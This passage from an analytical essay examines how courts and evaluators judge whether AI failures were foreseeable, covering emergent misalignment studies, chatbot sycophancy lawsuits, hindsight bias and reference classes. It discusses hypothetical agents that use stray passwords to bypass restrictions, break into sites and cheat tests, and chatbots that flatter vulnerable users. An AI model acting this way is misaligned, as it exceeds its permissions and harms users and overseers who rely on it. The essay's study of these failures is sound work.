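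The survey has limits too. Evans called it "a little survey" on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, and it asked how surprising each result would be, not how likely. Someone can find a result very surprising and still give it a 5 percent chance, which could justify a precaution that takes little effort. Evans also mentioned no theory on the podcast that had predicted the result, which is consistent with the survey. The follow-up work *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* calls the responses evidence of "an alarming gap" in the field's understanding.

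Whether emergent misalignment was foreseeable in January 2025 depends on how broadly one describes it. Researchers had shown by 2023 that further training on a small amount of data, even harmless data, could make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as a related but separate failure, because the model does more than stop refusing. A forecaster could therefore have predicted that further training might damage a model's safeguards, but apparently not that training on bad code might make a model hostile to people.

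The broad description already gave developers a reason to repeat the safety tests after any further training. But a developer who repeated only the refusal tests might have missed the problem, since Betley and colleagues found that their models behaved differently from ones that simply accept harmful requests. A developer in January 2025 could fairly be blamed for running no tests, but probably not for failing to check whether a coding model had become hostile.

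That excuse no longer applied once the results were published. In a later talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans reported that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appeared in models that reason before answering. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, it occurs across model families, sizes and training methods, but researchers still disagree about why it spreads so broadly. Its measured rate depends heavily on who judges the answers and how strictly.

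Researchers can now partly predict emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded a model's internal activity as it read the test questions, before any harmful training, and used it to predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be after the training. Developers today can foresee emergent misalignment mainly because it has happened many times, even though there is no agreed explanation for it.

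### When a mechanism can stand in for a record

A known mechanism can make a failure foreseeable without any earlier case, but only if the forecaster had reason to think the mechanism applied to the system. Suppose the pharmacy's agent was the first ever to use a stray password. Its developer would still have known that it had trained the agent to finish tasks, that the training didn't penalize unauthorized access, and that the agent could read files in which people often leave passwords. These facts make it a real possibility that the agent would use a password to get around a restriction. The developer could also have used them to choose precautions, such as hiding a password in a test server to see whether the agent uses it.

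In 2024, the developer could not have made a similar argument about insecure code and hostility to humans, because no accepted theory linked them. That case is closer to *Doughty*, where a simple experiment would have revealed that the covers erupted, but nobody had a reason to run it. This matters for the legal defence that a defect was undiscoverable, because a test may be easy to run even though no reasonable developer would have thought of it.

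A theory should also have a good track record before anyone relies on it. The idea that systems exploit gaps in their objectives has held up in games, chatbots and agents, so it is supported by a broad reference class of systems trained to maximize a score. A theory deserves less weight if it has never been tested, or if it predicts every kind of misbehavior, since some of its predictions are then bound to come true. To judge a theory fairly, an evaluator should look for predictions people wrote down in advance and count the ones that failed.

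Even a well-supported mechanism seldom gives a probability, so the developer has to test the new model to estimate one. Deliberately searching for the failure, for instance by optimizing prompts until one causes it, can confirm that the mechanism operates. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure doesn't show how likely it is. If the pharmacy's developer had hidden passwords in 1,000 ordinary test tasks and the agent had ignored all of them, the rate of misuse on such tasks would probably be below 0.3 percent. The developer would then know, without any earlier case, that the failure was a real possibility and roughly how common it could be.

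## How courts use earlier incidents

An injured person's lawyer usually looks for an earlier incident before trying to explain why the failure happened. Courts have rules on which earlier incidents a jury may hear about, and on whether a defendant can be liable when there are none. These rules serve much the same purpose as rules for choosing a reference class, though judges don't describe them that way.

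### Accidents that are similar enough

When someone sues the maker of a product in the United States, the judge decides whether the jury can hear about other people's accidents. Under the usual rule, as the Tenth Circuit (1999) stated it, accidents that happened in "substantially similar" circumstances can help prove that the product was defective or that the maker had notice of the danger. A maker has notice if it knew or should have known of the danger before the harm. The side that wants to use the accidents has to show the similarity.

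How similar earlier accidents must be depends on what the lawyer wants to prove. The leading cases on proving a defect and on proving notice both come from the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Under *Jackson v. Firestone* (1986), accidents used to prove a defect should have happened in similar circumstances and involved similar components. Under *Johnson v. Ford* (1993), "reasonable similarity" is enough to prove only notice, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana explained in *Edwards v. Permobil, Inc.* (2013). The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire likewise treats similarity as "a function of the theory of the case".

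In a 1980s case, a worker burned by hot grease from a General Electric fryer offered about fifteen reports of other young employees who had been burned while filtering the grease. One had dropped an object into the grease, as this worker had, while others had spilled it. The spill reports are weaker evidence that the fryer was badly designed for someone who drops things, but any of the reports could have alerted General Electric that people were getting burned during filtering.

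Some judges are wary of relaxing the test. One federal appeals court has expressly left open whether a looser standard applies to notice. In *Cooper Tire & Rubber Co. v. Crosby* (2001), Georgia's Supreme Court objected to a standard that would count even "barely" similar accidents, because juries would then hear about almost every earlier accident.

AI developers will probably argue that earlier incidents were too different to compare, as the helicopter maker Robinson did after a crash in Mississippi. In *Wells et al v. Robinson Helicopter Co., Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, 2015), Robinson objected that the other crashes involved helicopters of different models and ages, different circumstances and pilots of different skill. The plaintiffs replied that the crashes were substantially similar, and at least showed that Robinson knew about a dangerous rocking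 of the rotor mast before it sold the helicopter.

A developer can likewise point out that an earlier failure involved a different version of the model, with different tools and instructions. Similar components are harder to identify in an AI model. Two versions with nearly the same name may behave very differently, as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 did in Gray Swan's cheating tests. A court would learn more from test results for both versions than from their names.

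In the pharmacy case, another customer reported in February that the same agent had used a stray password. This report is strong evidence that the developer had notice, because it came a month before the harm. It also helps prove that the agent was defective, although nobody lost any data in February. If the February incident had involved a rival company's agent, it would be weak evidence of a defect in this one, but it could still show notice if the developer had read about it or should have.

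A defendant may also want the jury to hear that there were no earlier accidents. In *Forrest v. Beloit* (2005), a case about a paper-making machine, another federal appeals court considered whether the accident-free machines were nearly identical to the one in the case and used in similar conditions. It also considered how many the company had sold, how much people had used them, and whether the company would have heard about an accident. An AI developer that relies on a clean record should have to answer the same questions. A lack of complaints would mean little after only 500 runs, or even after a million if customers couldn't tell when the agent had used a stray password.

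Courts don't generally require an injured person who offers earlier accidents to show how many of the products were in use, so under the similarity test they treat fifteen burns the same way whether they came from a thousand fryers or a million.

### Whether the first victim can win

If courts always required an earlier incident to find a harm foreseeable, the first person harmed by a new kind of failure could never win. California's courts have debated this requirement for decades in cases about shops, hospitals and landlords whose visitors or tenants were attacked by strangers.

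By the early 1980s, several California appeal courts had held that a property owner didn't have to anticipate a crime unless similar crimes had happened there before. Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Isaacs v. Huntington Memorial Hospital*, Bird (1985) rejected this rule. A gunman had shot a doctor, Mervyn Isaacs, in a hospital parking lot in Pasadena. Isaacs had no evidence of earlier assaults in that lot, and the trial judge had ended the case partly for that reason. But the lot was across the street from the emergency room, where people had threatened others with knives and a rifle. The area had a lot of crime, and two of the lights beside the lot were out.

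Bird gave four reasons for abandoning the rule:

- It discouraged owners from making dangerous places safer. The first victim always lost, which gave the owner "one free assault".
- It was arbitrary, because nobody could say how similar, how recent or how close the earlier crimes had to be.
- It confused whether something was foreseeable with whether it had already happened.
- It took too many cases away from juries.

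The second reason is a legal version of the reference class problem. Threats in the emergency room count as similar to the shooting if the class is "armed violence at this hospital", but not if it is "shootings in this lot". Bird's solution was to consider all the circumstances and treat earlier incidents as evidence that is helpful but not required.

Eight years later, the court partly restored the old rule. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (Panelli, 1993), a woman whom a stranger had raped at her workplace in a San Diego shopping center argued that the center should have hired security patrols. Panelli replied for the majority that guards are expensive and that nobody knows how many it takes to deter crime. An owner therefore had to hire them only if violent crime was highly foreseeable, which a victim could "rarely, if ever" prove without similar earlier incidents on the property.

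Ann M. described bank robberies and purse snatchings at the center, but she had no evidence that its owner knew of them, and she conceded that they were unlike the attack on her. The owner routinely recorded violent crimes, and its records showed none. Panelli left open in a footnote whether violence at a very similar business next door might be enough. Justice Mosk dissented, arguing that the majority had revived a test the court had unanimously rejected.

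Later cases made it clearer that the evidence required depends on the precaution. In *Delgado v. Trax Bar & Grill* (2005), a man and his companions stared at a customer inside a bar, followed him out and beat him with the help of a larger group waiting in the parking lot. The appeal court ruled against the customer because there had never been a "coordinated gang attack" there before. The Supreme Court of California considered that reference class too narrow, since earlier incidents must be similar but need not be nearly identical.

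The few earlier fights at the bar weren't enough to require it to hire guards. But one of the guards it already had saw the staring and expected a fight, so the bar had a duty to take simple steps, such as trying to stop the group from following the customer. The court called its approach a sliding scale. It requires a burdensome precaution only if there was "heightened" foreseeability, shown by similar incidents or other signs of danger, while ordinary foreseeability is enough for a simple one.

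In *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), the Supreme Court of California set out the order of the steps. The court first identifies the precaution that the injured person says the defendant should have taken, then considers how burdensome it is, and finally considers the foreseeability of the conduct it would have prevented. In that case, a gang member had shot a 17-year-old at a mobile home park. The court thought refusing to rent to suspected gang members would lead to discrimination, so it would require this only if violence was extraordinarily foreseeable. It would require evicting existing tenants only if violence was highly foreseeable, and it found that two earlier shooting incidents at or near the park, together with complaints about the tenants, did not meet that standard.

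### A failure that no agent has shown before

The table shows what each California rule would require of the developer if the pharmacy's agent were the first ever to use a stray password.

| Rule | Question | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Prior similar incidents | Had the developer's agents done this before? | The first victim loses |
| Bird's rule | Did the agent's training, its tools and any near misses make this a danger worth planning for? | A jury could say yes |
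| Panelli's rule | If the precaution is expensive, such as having a person approve every action, had the developer's agents failed in a similar way? | Probably no duty to take that precaution |
| The sliding scale | Which precaution was missing, and was the failure foreseeable enough to justify it? | Probably a duty to hide passwords from the agent, but not to have a person approve every action |

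The old rule would work especially badly for AI. A developer can release a model to millions of people at once, so thousands could suffer the same harm before anyone reports it, whereas the first incident at a shopping center has one victim. The rule would also give developers a reason not to test, since a test that revealed the failure might count as an earlier incident.

The argument for requiring earlier incidents is that without them a jury can call almost anything foreseeable afterwards, which would in effect make the defendant an insurer. The sliding scale partly answers this argument by requiring more evidence as precautions become more expensive. It also resembles Lord Justice Diplock's approach in *Doughty*, because both start with what the defendant should have done.

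The California rules concern crimes by strangers, whom the law doesn't usually require people to control, so they don't transfer directly to AI. A developer whose own agent deletes records is more like a company whose machine injures someone, so the stricter requirements may not apply. The rules fit better when a person uses a chatbot to plan a crime.

### How probable is probable enough

A famous formula for weighing precautions comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, decided in 1947 by a federal appeals court in New York. A barge had broken loose in New York harbor and sunk while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of the precaution (B). The owner was careless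 if

B < P × L.

The new agent described earlier has a break-in rate of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 200, depending on the reference class. If a break-in costs the victim $50,000 on average, the expected loss is $5 per run at the lower rate and $250 at the higher one. The developer could limit the agent to approved websites for $1 per run, or pay someone $40 per run to watch it. We assume for simplicity that either would prevent every break-in.

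| Precaution | Cost per run | Worth taking at 1 in 10,000? | Worth taking at 1 in 200? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved websites only | $1 | Yes | Yes |
| A person watching | $40 | No | Yes |

The developer should limit the websites whichever class is right, so a court could find it careless for not doing so without choosing between them. The choice matters only for the more expensive precaution. (If the developer has already limited the websites, there is nothing left for the person watching to prevent, so the second precaution has to be judged by what it adds.)

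An evaluator can also use the formula to work out how much they need to know. Watching the agent is worthwhile if it breaks in on more than 1 run in 1,250, because $40 is 1/1,250 of $50,000. By the rule of three, about 3,750 test runs without a break-in would put the rate below that level. If the rate were 1 in 200, the agent would probably break in about 19 times in that many runs.

Courts rarely have figures this exact. Hand later acknowledged that these quantities can seldom be measured, and US juries usually hear reasonable care described in general terms, not as a formula. The calculation is least reliable for disasters, where P is very small and uncertain and L is very large.

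English law reached a similar position in *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*, which the Privy Council decided in 1966. The owners of two ships damaged at the wharf sued over the same fire as in the first *Wagon Mound* case. The judge in the first trial had found the fire unforeseeable, but a different judge found that the *Wagon Mound*'s officers would have thought a fire possible, though only in very exceptional circumstances.

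Lord Reid suggested that the evidence differed because the wharf's owners had carried on welding near the oil. If they had argued in the first case that a fire was foreseeable, they would have implied that they had been careless too. The shipowners, who sued in the second case, didn't have this problem. The courts therefore reached opposite findings on whether the same fire was foreseeable, partly because of who was suing.

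The Privy Council held the charterers liable even though the risk was small. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords had excused a cricket club whose players had hit a ball out of the ground only about six times in thirty years before one struck a woman in the road. Lord Reid explained that the *Bolton* decision didn't entitle people to ignore every small risk. A reasonable person would need a valid reason to ignore a small but real risk, such as the expense of removing it. The charterers had no such reason. The discharge was illegal and wasted their own oil, and the ship's engineer could easily have stopped it.

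A risk is real in this sense if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would not dismiss it as far-fetched. If the pharmacy's developer could have hidden stray passwords from its agent at almost no cost, a one-in-a-million risk might have been enough to require the developer to do so. The same risk would not justify paying a person to approve every action.

### The European directive

A negligence claim depends on whether the developer was careless, but under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, a maker must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Member states must adapt their own laws by the same date, and an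 injured person sues under those national laws.

Foreseeability helps determine whether a product is defective, meaning it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. A court must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes some misuse, such as the predictable behavior of children. It also considers how the product might change by learning after release. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior and that behavior causes harm. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that nobody could predict what its agent would do.

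The pharmacy's customer could claim for the allergic reaction under these rules, but the pharmacy could not claim for its lost records because the directive excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes.

Foreseeability also matters in a defence for undiscoverable defects. The manufacturer must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market, or later while the manufacturer still controlled it. The later period matters for models that developers run themselves, because a defect that was undiscoverable at release may become discoverable while the developer still controls the model.

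The relevant knowledge is the most advanced that was accessible, whether or not the manufacturer had it. In a 1997 case on the old directive, an adviser to the European Court of Justice said it would be unrealistic to expect a European manufacturer to know about research that someone in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a local journal. Most AI safety research is online and easy to find, so a developer would struggle to argue that it was inaccessible. The argument would be stronger for a rival's unpublished test results.

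This defence is narrower than the argument that no reasonable developer would have looked for the defect. On a literal reading of the directive, the defence fails if the defect could have been discovered. A developer might therefore lose the defence over a failure like emergent misalignment, which an easy test would have revealed, even if the developer had no reason to run that test.

The defence may also fail if the general danger was known. In 2001, an English judge applying the old rules decided a case about blood infected with hepatitis C. No test could identify the infected bags when they were supplied, but the judge held that the producers could not use the defence because they knew that some bags would be infected. A developer that knows its agents sometimes take forbidden shortcuts could face the same objection, even if no test could show which run would go wrong.

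Countries may still reach different results. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow this defence under the old directive, and the new one lets countries keep such rules. Anyone judging a claim therefore has to check national law as well as the directive.

### Notice in the chatbot lawsuits

Several US lawsuits accuse chatbot developers of ignoring warnings about their products. Two suits against OpenAI show that foreseeability depends heavily on the date and on which earlier incidents count as similar. The claims in both complaints are allegations, not court findings.

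Tech Justice Law filed the first case, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, in San Francisco. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, came to believe in early 2025 that he was Jesus Christ. His lawyers allege that OpenAI's GPT-4o encouraged this belief and then encouraged him to end his life. He attempted suicide on 28 March 2025 and survived. He is suing for defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

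To show that OpenAI knew of the danger, Tech Justice Law alleges that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff and that the company squeezed months of testing into a week. It also cites a former safety researcher's criticism that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". If true, these allegations suggest that OpenAI took too little care, but they don't identify the failure that harmed Lines. To establish that OpenAI should have known about that failure, his lawyers would need to show what longer testing would have revealed. The legal complaint comes closer to identifying the failure when it alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that people with mental illness were especially likely to become attached to a chatbot that simulates empathy.

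The other suit is *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), which the Florida Attorney General filed on 1 June, bringing claims under the state's consumer protection law and for public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI has known of ChatGPT's dangers since at least 2023. It quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the company acknowledged that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida also links ChatGPT to suicides, killings, delusions, invented legal citations and bad tax advice.

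This list is a very mixed reference class. A developer wouldn't learn from bad tax advice that its chatbot might encourage suicide. The 2023 report is better evidence of notice for the alleged help with shootings than for a chatbot that agrees with someone's delusions. The deaths on the list happened after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so they can't show what the company knew at the release, although the earlier ones may help show what it knew when it decided to keep offering the model.

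Both complaints also refer to sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. On 29 April, OpenAI admitted that the model's responses had been "overly supportive but disingenuous". This admission came a month after Lines attempted suicide and concerned a later version of the model, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI knew in March. It may still support an argument that earlier versions had a milder form of the same problem.

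There is better evidence from before the update.

| Date | What became public | How it bears on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them | Same tendency, in other models |
| March 2023 | Belgian newspapers reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai | Similar harm, from another company's product |
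| October 2023 | Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, including GPT-4, and linked it to the human ratings used in training | Same tendency in an OpenAI model, with a likely cause |
| October 2024 | A Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots | Similar harm, from another company's product |
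| February 2025 | OpenAI published rules for its models that included an instruction not to be sycophantic | OpenAI's own recognition of the problem |

Sycophancy in general was therefore clearly foreseeable before April 2025, and OpenAI could have tested the update for it with little effort. The company wrote in May 2025 that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. It also said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably made the problem worse. Eighteen months earlier, Sharma and colleagues had found that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, which gave OpenAI a reason to expect this effect.

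It is harder to say whether serious injury was foreseeable. The research on sycophancy mostly concerned wrong answers and biased feedback, not suicide. The Belgian and Florida deaths are closer to what happened to Lines, but they involved other companies' chatbots, so they would probably count for little in proving that GPT-4o was defective. They could matter more as evidence that OpenAI had notice of the danger, like the violence at the business next door in Panelli's footnote. Together with the research, they gave OpenAI a reason to test how its model responded to users who were delusional or suicidal. Such testing is a modest precaution, so the sliding scale would not require much evidence for it.

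The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In its answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm partly to misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The claim of unforeseeable use is harder to make for deaths after the lawsuit was filed, because the lawsuit gave OpenAI notice of the family's allegations.

In May 2025, a judge let Garcia's claims for negligence and product liability go ahead. At that early stage, the judge had to assume her allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that her son's death was foreseeable. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the case.

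## Hindsight and self-serving choices of class

Even a careful procedure for choosing a reference class can go wrong because people know the outcome or have an interest in the answer. The jurors in a case like Garcia's would know from the start that someone had died, and the lawyers on each side choose which earlier incidents to show them.

### What a known outcome does to an estimate

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a paper first published in 1975, gave students in Israel short descriptions of real but obscure events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the description. The others also read one of four possible endings, presented as the true one, though for most of them this ending was false. All the students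 then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the description. The table shows the average estimates for the war from one group of students.

| Ending | Students who heard no ending | Students who heard this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

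Fischhoff made 24 comparisons like these, using four events. In every comparison, people who had been told an ending gave it a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The estimated odds rose most for endings that had seemed unlikely, and severe AI failures usually seem unlikely beforehand.

Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff told students to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, their estimates of its probability still rose by 9.2 points. Other students had to guess what people who hadn't been told the outcome would say, and their guesses rose by 8.7 points. Jurors face much the same task when they decide what a reasonable developer would have expected.

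People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. A developer's staff could make the same honest mistake about whether they had expected a failure.

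### The drawbridge experiment

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the effect of hindsight by presenting an imaginary negligence case to 76 Stanford students in a half-hour recording with slides. A city had built a drawbridge that could trap ice and cause a flood. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge in winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million. By Learned Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator only if the chance of a preventable flood was more than 10 percent a year.

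One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting, before any flood, and 24 percent wanted to hire the operator. Another group heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. In this second group, 58 percent held the city liable for negligence, although three quarters of the first group had recommended the same decision.

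A third group heard the trial with an added warning from the judge, who reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of other ways the events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference, and 56 percent still held the city liable.

The study was small, and the students decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury. They also weren't told about the plaintiff's burden of proof, and a trial may encourage people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. A real jury might therefore show a smaller gap.

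### How large the effect is

Across many studies, the effect is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a similar average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. An effect of 0.39 means that a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 percent of people who don't. A shift of that size can easily change a verdict when many estimates are close to the threshold, as they were in the drawbridge study.

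The effect was larger for general-knowledge questions than for real events and case histories, so the average may overstate the bias in an incident investigation. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success from 2021, with 890 participants and an effect size of 0.60, and two failures from 2024 and 2025.

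Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Training people to judge their own performance may not help either. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants with and without training remembered their confidence before a task as closer to their actual results than it had been. Kamin and Rachlinski cite a few partial successes, in which people had to give reasons why something else might have happened. Incident investigators could be required to write down such reasons.

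### When the outcome is legitimate evidence

It can be reasonable to raise an estimate after learning the outcome. Suppose an evaluator thinks the new agent's break-in rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 runs or 1 in 200, and the agent then breaks in at least once during its first 1,000 runs. The chance of that was about 10 percent at the lower rate and 99 percent at the higher one, so the evaluator should now be about 91 percent sure of the higher rate.

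The evaluator can learn something about the agent from this, but not about what its developer could have known before those runs. The evaluator can fairly criticize the developer for starting with the wrong odds only if evidence available at the time favored the higher rate. The law article *Hindsight Evidence* criticizes courts for dealing with outcomes "in a scattershot fashion", without systematically considering what outcomes can prove.

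### How the outcome changes which cases look similar

Fischhoff also asked students to rate each fact about the war for relevance on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who had not been told how the war ended rated it 4.3 on average. The average was 5.8 among those who believed the British had won and 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

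Forecasters choose reference classes by deciding which features are relevant, so knowing the outcome probably affects that choice too. Someone who believes the British won may compare them with other armies that recovered from early defeats, a class that would have seemed less natural beforehand. Fischhoff didn't test this directly, because the students rated facts about a single event rather than earlier cases.

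In the pharmacy example, suppose the developer had received 300 reports of misbehaving agents by the end of February, including one of an agent using a stray password and 40 of agents sending messages to the wrong person. Almost any later failure would have had a precedent among them. After the allergy records disappeared in March, the password report would look like an obvious warning. If the agent had instead emailed those records to a stranger, investigators would have picked out the 40 reports of misdirected messages.

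An investigator can correct for this by looking at the whole file as it stood in February. If 60 reports looked at least as serious as the one about the password, the investigator has to ask whether the developer should have followed up all 60. The developer may well have been able to, but following up 60 reports is much more demanding than following up one.

### Choosing the class that helps

People with a stake in the result also tend to choose comparisons that suit them. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) studied pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where both sides compare salaries with those in similar districts. The districts that unions listed as similar paid more than those that boards listed. Strikes were more common where the two lists differed more, so the bias probably hurt both sides.

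Developers and their critics have similar incentives, and each side may want to reverse its position after a failure.

| | Before release | In a lawsuit after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The new agent is like our earlier agents, which rarely broke in. | The new agent is unlike the agents that broke in before, so those cases gave us no warning. |
| Critic | The new agent is unlike earlier agents, so their good record means little. | The new agent is like the agents that broke in before, so the developer had plenty of warning. |

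Either side may have an honest reason for changing position. A critic might say that the new agent has the same tendencies as earlier ones but is more skilled. In that case, the earlier agents' attempts would be a good warning of what the new one might try, even though their success rate would be a poor guide to whether it would succeed. The developer might be using its own models for comparison in one argument and a rival's in the other. To check, an evaluator can ask each side to list the features that make two agents similar, and apply the same list to both arguments.

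### Reference class tennis

In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Yudkowsky 2005), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson about whether anyone could forecast the arrival of advanced AI from past cases. Hanson suggested collecting earlier predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had a good idea of what that class would show before choosing it. He warned that if you start with an answer in mind, "your intended result will bias what you think is a relevant instance".

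Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes three people forecasting the effects of self-improving AI, each with a different reference class. One commenter compared it with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry, after which growth sped up enormously. Yudkowsky compared it with the origin of life. He later called such disputes "reference class tennis". Whatever happened, one of the three could say afterwards that their class had obviously been the right one.

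Yudkowsky accepts reference classes when the new case differs from the earlier ones no more than they differ from each other. For example, a student who has repeatedly finished homework a day before the deadline will probably do so again, whatever they plan. When there is no such class, Yudkowsky prefers to reason about causes and make only vague predictions. Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that people should compare how reliable their abstractions have been in the past. That comparison should include Yudkowsky's causal reasoning, which can be just as biased as a choice of class.

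The dispute over reference classes is sometimes easier to settle for AI failures than it was for Yudkowsky and Hanson. If there are records of many runs, Cheng's test can show which of two proposed classes predicts better. When the failure is rare or the new model is unlike all the others, the two sides keep arguing over which class to use.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, makes a related complaint about the term "outside view". It originally meant forecasting from a class of similar cases, but people had started using it for many other things, including trends, expert opinion, intuition and the feeling that an idea is too weird to be true. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. The other methods may be sound, but calling them the outside view gives them credibility from experiments that didn't test them. Kokotajlo wants people to stop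 using the term and name their method instead.

One reviewer thought this went too far, since people misuse plenty of useful words, and preferred just asking speakers to be more specific. Another reader still found it helpful to distinguish between arguments based on patterns and arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder proposal sensible but stood by the original.

Either version would improve a safety report. "On the outside view, a break-in is unlikely" could be based on 200,000 recorded runs or on three incidents that someone happened to remember. Kokotajlo would call the three incidents an analogy, which can suggest a danger but can't establish how often it occurs.

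### Those who could look and don't

A developer can also influence the reference class by deciding what to test. Rane calls the result the foreseeability paradox. Ordinary people can't predict harmful AI behavior because it often differs from human behavior in unexpected ways. Developers could learn to predict much of it, but they have the least incentive to investigate or to share what they find.

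Rane proposes that regulators and courts start from several presumptions:

- People will mistakenly attribute human qualities to AI systems, so developers have to allow for this in their safety tests.
- Developers need incentives to test and to share the results, such as legal requirements or, in some cases, protection from liability.
- AI behavior is less predictable than human behavior, unless the developer provides evidence to the contrary.
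- AI shouldn't make decisions that could seriously harm people, unless the developer or user can justify it.

A developer could rebut a presumption by publishing a full analysis of the model's behavior or by showing that independent testers had tried it on a representative sample of real uses. Rane also wants outsiders to be able to check the data and code, and wants a new review whenever someone uses the model for a different purpose.

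The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all publish safety results, so Rane overstates the secrecy by writing that they publish no such tests. But the companies largely control what those results cover, so the incentive problem remains.

An obvious objection to basing liability on knowledge is that it discourages testing. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an agent misuses stray passwords. This would cost customers $10 million, and fixing the problem beforehand would cost $4 million. A developer that doesn't test can say it didn't know and expects to pay for only a quarter of the losses, so not testing costs it $500,000 on average (20 percent of $2.5 million). Testing and fixing any problem costs $800,000 on average, plus the cost of the test. The developer saves money by not testing, even though the fix costs less than the harm.

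The incentive reverses if courts hold the developer liable for what a proper test would have shown. Skipping the test then costs $2 million on average, which is more than running it. Courts in negligence cases already consider what a defendant should have known, but they may struggle to decide which tests a reasonable developer would have run. Rane's presumption avoids part of this difficulty because a developer that can't show good tests loses its protection.

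The presumption doesn't fully solve the problem. A developer that publishes a worrying result may meet Rane's openness requirement but also give plaintiffs proof of notice. To avoid this, it could run only tests it expects to pass, so the demand for independent testers and representative tasks matters. Any protection from liability should also depend on whether the developer acted on what it found.

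### Writing forecasts down and scoring them

The simplest protection against both hindsight and self-interest is for the developer to record its reference classes and forecasts before releasing the model. Then it can't misremember its forecast or switch to a more convenient class without anyone noticing. The record should also include the classes the developer rejected and why.

Someone can score the forecasts later, and scoring many of them gives much more evidence about a reference class than a single disaster would. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a developer lists 20 failure modes and forecasts whether each will occur at least ten times in the first million uses. One reference class gives a 10 percent chance for every failure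 mode, and another gives 40 percent. If eight of them occur that often, the first class scores 0.33 and the second 0.24, so the second gave more accurate forecasts.

OpenAI has tried something close to this with the deployment simulation described earlier, which replays past conversations with a new model. OpenAI can check its forecasts by making the same measurements after release. TokenFeed's *OpenAI taught AI to fail in private before it fails in public* reports that the company finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at data from real use.

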